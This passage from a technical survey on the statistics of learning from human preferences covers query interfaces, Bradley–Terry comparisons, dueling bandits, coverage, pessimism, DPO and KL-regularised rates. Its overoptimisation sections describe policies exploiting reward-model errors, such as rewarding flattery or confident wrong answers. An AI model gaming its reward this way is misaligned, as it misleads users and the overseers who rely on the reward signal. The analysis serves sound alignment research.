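3. Otherwise it computes, for each remaining candidate, how much better the response is than the baseline. If all the answers lie within a small tolerance of each other, the interface returns one of them and asks nobody.
4. If the answers differ by more than that, raters compare the response with the baseline m times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference by inverting the link function, so under the Bradley–Terry model 60 wins in 100 again become a difference of 0.41.
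5. The interface discards every candidate whose squared errors on the differences measured so far add up to too much.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of correctness and clarity, and the baseline is D, which is wrong and unclear. B is correct but unclear, C is wrong but half clear, and A is correct and clear. Comparing B with D shows that correctness is worth 0.6. Comparing C with D shows that half clarity is worth 0.2, so full clarity is worth 0.4. Every remaining candidate reward function therefore gives A a value of 1.0, so no rater has to read A.

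The number of queries the interface needs depends on the eluder dimension d of the class of reward functions. In a sequence of responses, a response is a surprise at threshold ε′ if two reward functions in the class differ by at least ε′ on it, even though their squared differences on all earlier responses add up to at most ε′². The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every response is a surprise at the same threshold, where the threshold can be any value no smaller than the chosen accuracy. For weighted sums of features, d is about the number of features, up to logarithmic factors, and for K unrelated options it is about K.

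Now take any reinforcement-learning algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best, even if every reward it receives is off by up to g(ε). Wang and colleagues proved that with their interface the algorithm needs no more samples than it would with true rewards. The number of human comparisons is of order

d² / (α² · g(ε)²)

up to logarithms, where α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward differences. One factor of d counts the responses that raters have to judge, and the other comes from the number of repeat comparisons for each. The result assumes that the class contains the true reward function and that the link function is known.

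The human workload therefore depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how many responses the algorithm samples. If raters judged every sample, their work would grow with the length of training, and training would have to pause for them. InstructGPT avoided this by fitting its reward model in advance, but that model has nothing like step 3, which detects when other reward functions that fit the data equally well would give different rewards.

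The factor d² arises partly because the interface has to work with any algorithm. For one family of problems, the interface needs a number of comparisons that grows with d³. Wang and colleagues reduced this to a number that grows with d by building comparisons into the learning algorithm itself.

### When comparisons cannot identify the best policy

The assumptions about the link function are necessary. Wang and colleagues gave two examples in which a learner knows every win probability exactly and still cannot tell which policy is best.

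In one, the learner doesn't know the link function. Among three responses, the first beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 80%, and the first beats the third 90.3%. The logistic function explains these numbers with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A line with a slight bend explains them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. One policy always gives the second response, for a reward of 0. Another gives the first response 61% of the time and the third 39%. This gamble is worth −0.02 under the logistic function and +0.005 under the bent line, so the best policy depends on a function that the comparisons don't reveal. (The published proof prints the two percentages in reverse order, which would make the gamble worse in both cases.)

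In the other example, raters never make a mistake, so the first response always beats the second and the second always beats the third. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these results, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. Choosing the first or third response with equal probability has an expected reward of −0.25 in one case and +0.25 in the other. Because the learner can infer the size of a difference only from how often raters make mistakes, it can learn only the order from perfect raters.

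Knowing the order of the responses is enough if the learner can give the best response to every prompt. But the best policy under a KL penalty depends on the sizes of the rewards, so the learner needs those as well.

### Lopsided comparisons

Between these extremes, raters are nearly always right when the difference is large. The slope of the logistic function at a reward difference z is σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), the probability of one outcome times the probability of the other. The table shows how many comparisons it takes to estimate a difference with a standard error of 0.1.

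| Reward difference | Better response wins | Slope | Most information per judgement | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 bit | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.84 bits | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.53 bits | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.06 bits | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.0007 bits | 2.2 million |

The slope shrinks by a factor of about e for every additional unit of reward difference. In the theorem of Wang and colleagues, the number of comparisons grows even faster, with the inverse square of the slope. For d = 10 and g(ε) = 0.1, the theorem gives about 260,000 comparisons if rewards differ by at most 1, and about 230 million if they differ by up to 5 (ignoring constants and logarithms). The square overstates the difficulty of estimating a single reward difference. With a small slope, the learner has to measure the win rate more precisely, but outcomes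 also vary less when the win rate is near 100%, which cancels one of the two factors of the slope.

Labelers agreed on 72.6% of the InstructGPT comparisons, which seems to put those data in the favourable part of the table. If all pairs were equally far apart and everyone followed the same Bradley–Terry model, the better response would win 84% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.6. By contrast, when a mathematics question has one right answer, raters who can check it will almost never prefer a wrong one.

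Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) noted in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that every earlier guarantee for collecting comparisons during training grew exponentially with R_max, the largest possible reward difference. Some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable, but Chen and colleagues traced it to the choice of which responses to compare. Suppose two candidates have rewards of 9 and 10. If each is compared with a response worth 0, they win 99.988% and 99.995% of the time, and it takes about 111,000 comparisons per candidate before the gap between their win rates reaches two standard errors. If they are compared with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough. Wang and colleagues' interface compares everything with one random baseline, so its comparisons become more lopsided as the policy improves.

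Chen and colleagues' algorithm replaces the opponent at intervals. It starts with the reference model as the opponent and trains a policy to win as often as possible. That policy becomes the next opponent. When the opponent is far below the best policy, the best policy would win almost every duel, so a policy trained to come close to that win rate must be better than the opponent by at least a fixed amount of reward. After about R_max intervals, the opponent is good enough for comparisons to be informative. The algorithm then needs a number of comparisons of order

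d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ) / ε²

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ the permitted chance of failure. The main proof assumes that win probabilities are weighted sums of d features.

This answers the theoretical question, but the seventh power is large. At R_max = 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000, while exp(R_max) is about 148. Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ is smaller than exp(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21, and smaller than exp(2 · R_max), which is roughly 1/α², only when R_max exceeds about 7.

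In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model in place of human raters, the model trained with the algorithm won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts after three rounds. The model trained with iterative DPO, which has no special exploration, won 72.4%. The difference is too small to confirm an exponential saving. A more direct test of the explanation varied only the opponent in iterative DPO. The trained model beat the initial model 89% of the time when one response in each training pair came from the initial model, and 91% when both came from the current model. But with the initial model as the opponent, rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds, as one would expect if the trained model was winning too easily to learn.

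### Why two upper bounds do not prove a gap

An upper bound describes what one algorithm needs according to one proof. A better algorithm or proof can lower it, as happened with the exp(R_max) factor. Comparing upper bounds for preferences and rewards therefore doesn't show which kind of feedback is harder to learn from.

Comparing regret bounds for different methods can wrongly suggest that preferences teach more than rewards. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved a regret bound of order H² · √(SAT) for learning from preferences, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. They compare it with an earlier bound of H² · √(S²A²T) for a related algorithm that sees rewards. With ten states and ten actions, the bound for preferences is ten times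 smaller. This difference comes from the methods, because a learner who sees the rewards can simulate the comparisons, so preferences cannot be more informative than the rewards behind them.

To prove that one kind of feedback is harder to learn from than another, theorists must show that a lower bound for the first, which holds for every algorithm, exceeds an upper bound for the second. They have done this for duels without an underlying reward.

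### When the learner has to use weak opponents

If no reward explains the choices, "best option" needs another definition. It could mean the Borda winner, the option that wins most often against an opponent drawn at random from all the others. Unlike a Condorcet winner, a Borda winner always exists. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, proved that the lowest achievable regret, measured by these win rates (Borda scores), is of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithms. For K = 1,000 and T = 100,000 this is about 21,500, compared with 10,000 for the √(KT) of ordinary bandits, and the ratio grows with T.

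Their proof divides the options into a good half and a bad half. Good options beat each other 50% of the time and beat bad ones 90% of the time, except that one good option beats bad ones slightly more often, with probability 0.9 + ε. That option still wins only half of its duels with other good options, so the learner can find it only by matching good options against bad ones. Each such duel adds about 0.2 to the regret, because a good option has a Borda score of 0.7 and a bad one 0.3.

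Detecting the advantage takes about 1/ε² of these duels for each good option, for a total loss of order K/ε². A learner who instead settles for any good option loses about ε per round, or εT in all. The two losses are equal when ε is about (K/T)^(1/3), and each is then of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Like spam filtering with paid readings, the problem belongs to the T^(2/3) class of partial monitoring games.

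No Bradley–Terry model could produce these preferences. Under such a model, a response with a higher reward would also tend to beat the other good responses, so the learner could discover it without using weak opponents.

*Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) shows that regret is still at least of order d^(2/3) · T^(2/3) when win probabilities depend on d known features of each pair. This bound holds even when the probabilities never change, so the difficulty doesn't depend on an adversary.

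The slower rate depends on counting regret for both options in a duel. As Wu and colleagues point out, a learner can estimate an option's Borda score by matching it against random opponents, and each result is then an ordinary bandit reward. Finding the Borda winner this way is as easy as finding the best option in a bandit problem, and if only the first option's regret counts, √T regret is achievable again. The slower rate therefore matters little when the raters are paid labelers rather than users who need the answer.

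### Preferences that go in circles

Groups can have circular preferences even if each member is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses P, Q, R, another third Q, R, P, and the rest R, P, Q. Then P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each in two thirds of comparisons. No reward function can reproduce this, because P would need a higher reward than Q, Q than R, and R than P.

The von Neumann winner is a policy, usually a random mixture of responses, that wins at least half the time against every other policy. One exists for any set of preferences. It is the equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a response and the payoff is the chance of winning the comparison. In the example, it gives each response a third of the time. If P beats Q 60% of the time, Q beats R 70% and R beats P 80%, the von Neumann winner gives P with probability 1/3, Q with 1/2 and R with 1/6.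 Q and R both have a Borda score of 0.55 in that case, so the two definitions can lead to quite different policies.

Finding a von Neumann winner needn't be harder than solving a bandit problem. Wang and colleagues let two learning algorithms play against each other, giving the winner of each comparison a reward of 1 and the loser 0. Because each algorithm's opponent keeps changing, both must handle adversarial rewards, as EXP3 does. For a single choice among K options, algorithms with regret of order √(KT) over T rounds reach an ε-approximate winner after about K/ε² comparisons, the same order as for ordinary rewards. For a class of problems with H steps and d features, the same theorem gives a bound of order d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷. The bound is this large because of the regret bound then available for the underlying algorithm, and there is no proof that learning from comparisons requires that many.

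Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, applied the idea to language models, with a KL penalty for both players. They also compared a Bradley–Terry reward model with a preference model that takes both responses as input together, both trained from the same Llama 3 model on the same data. On the reasoning part of the RewardBench test, the preference model picked the better response 94.8% of the time and the reward model 87.8%. On ordinary chat, the reward model did slightly better, with 99.4% against 98.9%.

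This is weak evidence for circular preferences. Reading two solutions side by side may make errors easier to spot, whether or not a common reward exists. Ye and colleagues also mention that Bradley–Terry models typically predict only about 70% of human choices, but noise alone could explain that.

### Rankings of more than two responses

A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, but it contains less information than 36 independent comparisons could. There are 9! = 362,880 possible rankings, so a ranking contains at most 18.5 bits, while 36 independent comparisons could contain up to 36. A ranking can still provide more information per response read, up to about 2 bits compared with half a bit for a single pair.

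Wang and colleagues analysed rankings under the Plackett–Luce model, in which the rater ranks responses from the top down, picking each from those left with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Comparisons between pairs that share no response are then independent, so a ranking of nine contains four independent comparisons. Including many copies of the same two responses in one list could reduce the number of queries by a factor of order K, where K is here the length of the list, until a single list supplies all m comparisons. Wang and colleagues doubt that this gain is real, because a person who sees several copies of the same pair is unlikely to judge each one independently.

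If raters only name their favourite, longer lists may not improve the regret rate at all. *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (Gajane, 2024) studies learners that show m options and see only the winner. Borda regret is still of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, with a matching lower bound. In this model, an option's chance of winning is an average over pairwise duels, so the learner gets little more information from a long list than from a pair.

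### Comparing or rating

The comparisons in the table should be judged against the scores that people could actually give. A Bradley–Terry rater can be described as someone who forms an impression of the difference between two responses, with a random error whose standard deviation is about 1.8, and reports only which response seemed better. If the rater reported the impression itself, the learner could estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.1 by averaging about 330 reports. To reach the same standard error from comparisons, the learner needs 400 when the responses are equally good, about a fifth more than the number of reports. When the true difference is 5, it needs 15,000, about 46 times the number of reports.

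This calculation assumes that people add no further error when they turn their impressions into numbers. Wu and colleagues call numerical feedback harder to gauge and prone to error. The same concern, that human scores are noisier, led Shah and colleagues (2014) to study when comparing works better than scoring. Raters may also differ in how strict they are. If one rater scores everything a point lower than another, this doesn't change which of two responses the rater prefers, but it distorts the difference between scores from two people.

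Suppose a rating of a single response has an error with standard deviation s, in units of reward. The difference between two independent ratings has a variance of 2s², while an estimate of that difference from one comparison has a variance of about 4 if the responses are equally good. The comparison is therefore more precise if s is above 1.4. The Bradley–Terry model treats choices as based on noisy impressions, with an error of about 1.3 per response, so comparisons become the better choice once ratings are about 10% noisier than those impressions. If the responses differ by 5, s would have to exceed 8.7 for the comparison to be more precise.

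## Why does the cost not grow with the number of possible responses?

Doubling a vocabulary from 50,000 to 100,000 tokens raises K, the number of possible 100-token responses, from 10^470 to 10^500. Any bound proportional to K grows by a factor of 10^30, yet no developer would need more raters. The reward model learns from raters how much each quality of a response matters, and the number of these qualities, d, can stay the same when the vocabulary doubles.

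Bounds in terms of d instead of K hold only when the reward depends on those d features alone and the comparisons involve the features that distinguish the final policy's responses. If either condition fails, the reward model can give its highest scores to responses that people dislike.

### Learning d weights instead of K rewards

The usual assumption, which Xiong and colleagues also make, is that the reward is a weighted sum of features,

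r(x, y) = θ₁ · φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_d · φ_d(x, y)

where the learner knows the features φ and has to estimate the weights θ. In the example for the interface of Wang and colleagues, the features were correctness (worth 0.6) and clarity (worth 0.4), and comparing B with D and C with D was enough to work out A's reward.

With a limited number of comparisons, their errors also affect the estimate of A's reward. About 440 comparisons of B with D and 400 of C with D estimate each difference in reward with a standard error of 0.1. Since C is only half clear, the weight of clarity is twice the difference between C and D, so the weight's standard error is 0.2. The table adds a response E, which is correct and clear but also flatters the reader.

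| Response | Correct | Clear | Flattering | Estimated reward above D | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 + the weight of flattery | unlimited |

The two weights also determine the reward of every other response that differs only in correctness and clarity, whether there are four of them or 10^500. They do not determine E's reward, because E flatters and none of the compared responses does. Flattery weights of −0.8 and +0.8 fit the comparisons equally well, and a million more comparisons among B, C and D would not distinguish between them.

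Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, proved this for the problem of choosing which pairs of responses to show raters. Their bounds depend only on d and the number of comparisons, even with infinitely many possible responses, and a lower bound matches them up to constants and logarithms. They also note that comparing two excellent responses gives little information if their features are almost the same.

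### How accurate the weights are

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed the standard method, which fits the weights by maximum likelihood to n comparisons. Let zᵢ be the difference between the features of the two responses in pair i, and let Σ be the average of the matrices zᵢzᵢᵀ. With probability 1 − δ, the estimate θ̂ satisfies

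√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ c · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where θ* stands for the true weights. (This leaves out a small term that deals with features no pair varied.) The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward differences over the pairs that raters compared. With 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, the right-hand side is about 0.1 before multiplying by c, for any K. The constant c grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because lopsided comparisons provide so little information.

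This bound covers only pairs like those in the data. It does not include the error in E's reward, because no compared pair differed in flattery.

### Why the highest estimate can be a bad choice

A learner who picks the response with the highest estimated reward can fail however large n is. Zhu and colleagues proved this with an abstract example of four responses. The two relevant features could be flattery, with a weight of −1, and helpful headings, with a weight of 0.1. A plain response is then worth 0, one with headings 0.1, a flattering one −1, and a flattering one with headings −0.9.

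Raters compare the two flattering responses n − 1 times. They compare the plain response only once, against the flattering response without headings, which has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, maximum likelihood makes the weight of flattery positive, because no other comparison contradicts that result. The learner then picks a flattering response and loses at least 1. Comparing the two flattering responses more often improves only the estimate for headings, so the expected loss never falls below 0.1.

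Pessimism avoids this failure. The learner considers all weights within the error bound, finds the lowest value they give each policy, and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. With probability 1 − δ, the true weights are among those considered, so the lowest value of a flattering response is at most its true value of −0.9 or −1, whatever the single rater chose.

In the linear model, this amounts to subtracting a penalty from each estimate. The penalty is the error bound times a factor that measures how poorly the data cover the response. With 10,000 comparisons, the factor is about 1 for headings alone and about 100 for any flattering response. As the number of comparisons n grows, the penalty for headings shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the penalty for flattery stays the same.

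For the general case, Zhu and colleagues proved that the pessimistic policy's loss is at most

c · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ̄* − v)‖

where φ̄* is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses and v is a fixed reference vector, such as the features of a common response. The last factor involves only the best policy. A learner without pessimism needs good estimates for every response that might come out on top, and with 10^500 candidates some bad ones are likely to have inflated scores. Pessimism needs good data about the best policy and can leave the rest uncertain. On the hardest problems with a given coverage, no method can beat this bound by more than a constant factor.

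### Filling in the missing feedback

A reward model replaces missing values with predictions, which statisticians call imputation. EXP3 instead divides each observed loss by the probability of making that choice. This method, called importance weighting, avoids bias but has high variance.

Importance weighting can also estimate the value of a new policy from old samples, by weighting each sampled response by π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). Suppose the new policy gives each of the 100 tokens in a response 10% more probability than the reference model does. The weight is then 1.1^100, or about 13,800. That response would count as much as thousands of responses with weights near 1, so the estimate would depend on whether the sample included it.

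The reward model's score uses no such ratio. In the table, A's reward has a standard error of 0.22 even if the reference model never produces A, whereas importance weighting would then have no sample to reweight. But the reward model's scores can be biased where data are thin. If the fitted weight of flattery is 0 and the true weight is −0.8, E's score is 0.8 too high, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

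### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient measures how far a policy differs from the data. If the responses that raters judged came from π_ref, the coefficient is the largest value of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses. In the running example, the best policy for β = 0.1 produces A 98% of the time and the reference model produces it 25% of the time, so the coefficient is 0.98 / 0.25 ≈ 3.9.

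It enters offline guarantees through a short calculation. Let e(y) be the error in the estimated reward of response y. The policy's mean squared error is

Σ π(y) · e(y)² = Σ π_ref(y) · [π(y) / π_ref(y)] · e(y)² ≤ coverage coefficient × Σ π_ref(y) · e(y)²

A small average error on the reference model's responses therefore limits the average error on the new policy's responses, but the limit is looser by a factor of the coverage coefficient. Since the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a coefficient of 3.9 requires 3.9 times as many comparisons for the same limit. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in its overview of earlier work, describes offline guarantees of this type as combining a coverage term with the complexity of the class of reward functions, divided by the number of samples.

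The ratio of probabilities is often too strict a measure when responses share features. If the reference model never produces A, the ratio is infinite. The factor in the theorem of Zhu and colleagues is only √10, or about 3.2, when half of the comparisons are between B and D and half between C and D. For E both measures are infinite. (The ratio also limits how quickly training can find rare responses, which is a matter of computation and not of human labels.)

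### Reward overoptimisation

Errors in the imputed rewards do little harm while the policy stays close to the responses that raters saw. But reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. The true reward often rises at first and then falls while the learned reward keeps rising, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Its "gold" scores determined the preferred response in 100,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling, which draws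 N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With s for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward followed

best-of-N: s · (a − b · s)

PPO: s · (a − b · log s)

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. Under the first formula, the gain is largest at s = a/(2b) and has vanished at s = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula after experiments with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

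Several of their results suggest that the reward models lacked information. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the preferred response little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not raise the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the stronger policy did not exploit the reward model's errors sooner.

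Gao and colleagues show that if the errors were normally distributed and independent of a normally distributed true reward, selecting for a higher score would still raise the true reward, but by less than the increase in score. The decline therefore requires a different kind of error, such as large overestimates for responses unlike those in the data.

Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a form of pessimism because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, it acted like early stopping. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The KL penalty applies to any departure from the reference model, whereas pessimism penalizes only departures that the comparisons leave uncertain.

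An ensemble of reward models comes closer to pessimism. The models should agree where the data determine the reward. When they disagree, the developer can use the lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that ensembles reduce overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their theory, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. If the KL divergence may not exceed a budget D, no method can improve on the reference model by more than

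σ · √(2 · min{D, log(1 + 2pn)})

The second term arises because a dataset of n comparisons contains at most 2n different responses, and the learner knows nothing about any others. The best of m normal draws lies about σ · √(2 log m) above the average, and here m is at most 2n. Any budget beyond the second term is wasted, so a hundred times as many comparisons make only about log 100 = 4.6 more units of KL divergence useful. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by about a quarter.

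Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in the number of comparisons. The close fit is surprising because the theory assumes that responses share no features, so judging one reveals nothing about the reward of another. The result suggests that the returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly once the policy is free to search for the best response. It doesn't show that reward models fail to generalise, since the parameter p can account for some generalisation between prompts.

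The formula gives an upper limit on the gain and does not predict a decline. For every budget, Aouad and colleagues constructed a dataset, a reference policy and a reward model that together achieve a fixed fraction of that limit. Overoptimisation is therefore avoidable in principle if the reward model does not overrate responses outside its data.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which one can solve for the reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, a policy π is the best one for the reward

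r̂(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and fits π to the raters' choices. It still imputes rewards for responses that nobody judged, but the policy's probabilities now determine those rewards.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines how many comparisons each of the two methods needs. Both need the same number if the reward and the logarithm of the policy's probability ratio are weighted sums of the same features of a complete response, because both methods then estimate the same d weights. The numbers differ when the policy generates a response token by token.

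Suppose β = 1 and two possible first tokens, A and B, have equal rewards and equal probability under the reference model. After A, the reference model always adds a token with reward 1. After B, it adds a token with reward 1 half the time and a token with reward 0 otherwise. The best policy chooses A about 1.5 times as often as B because A leads to better continuations. A reward model has to learn only the tokens' rewards, whereas a DPO policy also has to learn what the reference model would write next.

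The reward implied by a DPO policy can depend on more features than the true reward does, so learning it can require more comparisons. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the reward of the first token. With n comparisons, a reward model restricted to k non-zero weights has a mean squared error of order k · log d / n on the compared pairs. The policy's implied reward depends on all d features, and its error is at least of order d/n. They also cite evidence that a reward model with frozen features can work well with 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, these expressions give 345/n for the reward model and 1,000/n for DPO, so DPO would require about three times as many comparisons for the same error.

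The proof has two limitations. The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least of order d², about a million comparisons in this example. The best rate for the reward model requires a search over sets of k features. A more practical estimator has a guaranteed error of order √(k · log d / n), which is 0.019 at a million comparisons, while d/n is only 0.001. The theorem therefore does not show that the practical estimator beats DPO at that size. Developers also don't normally restrict a reward model to a few weights.

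The experiments avoid these restrictions but are small. Shi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once as a reward model and once with DPO. When labels were scarce, the reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implied reward for both helpfulness and safety. This supports the direction of the theoretical result but does not establish the size of the difference.

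### When the true reward is outside the model class

Most of these guarantees assume realizability, meaning that some setting of the reward model's weights reproduces the true reward exactly. Suppose that, in a hesitant tone, a correct answer is worth 0.6 and a wrong one is worth 0. A confident tone adds 0.4 to a correct answer but subtracts 0.4 from a wrong one, because it misleads the reader. Raters compare confident correct answers with hesitant correct ones, and hesitant correct answers with hesitant wrong ones.

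A reward model with one weight for correctness and one for confidence fits these comparisons perfectly. It gives a confident wrong answer a score of 0.4, but the true value is −0.4. Training would therefore reward confident mistakes on questions the policy cannot answer. More comparisons of the same kind would only shrink the estimated uncertainty around the wrong value. Pessimism would not help either, because its error bound covers only reward functions in the class.

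Adding a third feature, for answers that are both correct and confident, makes the model class include the true reward. But the comparisons do not separate this feature from confidence, so the value of a confident wrong answer becomes undetermined, like the value of flattery. A pessimistic learner would now avoid such answers until raters had judged some. A richer model class can thus replace an undetected error with a gap in coverage, but filling that gap requires more varied data.

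The choice between the two training methods also depends on which class is too small. The table gives Shi and colleagues' results for unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

| | True reward in the reward class | True reward outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy in the policy class | Both methods find it | DPO does at least as well |
| Best policy outside it | Fitting a reward model first does at least as well | Either can do better |

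An earlier analysis, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, reached a similar conclusion for the top right case. When the reward class is mismatched, the reward-model route has a constant error that more data cannot remove, while in DPO the choice of β can limit the effect. Shi and colleagues expect the policy class to be too small more often in practice, because a policy has to represent the reference model's likely continuations as well as the reward.

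A large enough neural network can represent almost any reward, but the guarantees then become much weaker. In *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023) object that known, fixed features are unrealistic because developers train all layers of a reward model. They assume instead that the reward is a smooth function of its inputs, and their bound replaces d with a measure called information gain. For weighted sums, information gain is about d · log T, where T is the number of comparisons. For a common class of smooth functions of d inputs, it grows like (log T)^(d+1). With ten inputs and 100,000 comparisons, these expressions are about 115 and 5 × 10^11. The bound divides them by √T, about 316, so it is informative for weighted sums but useless for this class of smooth functions.

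For other non-linear reward functions, Zhu and colleagues' bound includes a term that does not shrink as n grows. Chen and colleagues' tighter bound removes this term, but only if the comparisons provide information about every direction in which the weights could change. A network with 6 billion weights and 100,000 comparisons cannot meet this condition, because each comparison covers only one direction. A bound of √(d/n) would also be about 245 for such a network, which is too large to be meaningful. Reward models still work with this much data, so the number of weights must greatly overstate how much they have to learn from raters. Nobody has derived the right number for a full-sized network.

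Experiments with gold reward models only partly test realizability. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with the same architecture as the reward models that learned from it. Aouad and colleagues used different model families, Llama for the gold scores and Qwen for the reward models, but the "true" reward was still the output of a language model. Human preferences may be harder for a reward model to represent. If so, these experiments underestimate the error that remains no matter how many comparisons are collected.

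## Does the penalty for leaving the reference model change the rates?

With a KL penalty in the objective, small errors in the estimated rewards cause much less loss. Halving the errors cuts the loss to about a quarter, whereas without a penalty the worst-case loss only halves. The number of judgements a learner needs to come within ε of the best policy therefore grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and regret grows with a power of log T instead of √T.

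Bandit feedback still appears to multiply the number of rounds by about K. The faster rates also apply only when "best" means the best policy under the penalty. A developer who wants the single best response has to make the penalty so weak that the slower rates return.

### The best policy and the cost of missing it

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

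The reward r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm. Now define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so π* is the best policy and its value is β · log Z. Any other policy π has a value lower by exactly β · KL(π, π*). *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) also uses this identity.

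In the running example with four responses and β = 1, a policy that always chooses A has a KL divergence of log(1/0.40) = 0.91 from π*, so its value is 0.91 below the best.

### Why small reward errors cost so little

A learner has only an estimate of the reward and puts it into the same formula. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two responses, β = 1, and the better response is worth 1 more. The best policy then gives the better response 73.11% of the time. A learner who estimates the difference as 1.2 gives it 76.85% of the time and falls short by

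0.7685 · log(0.7685/0.7311) + 0.2315 · log(0.2315/0.2689) ≈ 0.0037

If the estimate is 1.1, the shortfall is only about 0.00095, so half the error costs about a quarter as much.

The objective is flat at its maximum, and the shortfall therefore has no part that is proportional to the error. For small errors it is approximately

Var(e) / (2β)

where e(y) is the error in the estimated reward of response y and the variance runs over responses drawn from π*. An error that is the same for every response has no variance and costs nothing.

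Without a penalty, the learner in this example would lose nothing, since it would pick the better response in either case. But when the responses are so close that the true difference is about as large as the error, it often picks the wrong one and loses the whole difference. Its expected loss in the worst case is about 0.34/√n after n comparisons of the two responses. With the penalty and β = 1, the expected shortfall is about 1/(2n) whatever the true difference. Reaching 0.01 takes about 1,200 comparisons without the penalty and 50 with it, and reaching 0.001 takes about 116,000 without it and 500 with it.

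Earlier analyses of the penalised objective, including Xiong and colleagues', still gave 1/ε². Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, explain that these analyses used methods from ordinary bandits, which bound the effect of reward errors on the learner's policy and on π* separately. In the example, overestimating the better response's reward by 0.2 raises the estimated reward of the learner's policy by 0.154 and that of π* by 0.146. Adding the two gives a bound of 0.30, about 80 times the true shortfall, whereas the effects actually almost cancel because the policies are nearly the same.

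### Faster learning when the reference model covers everything

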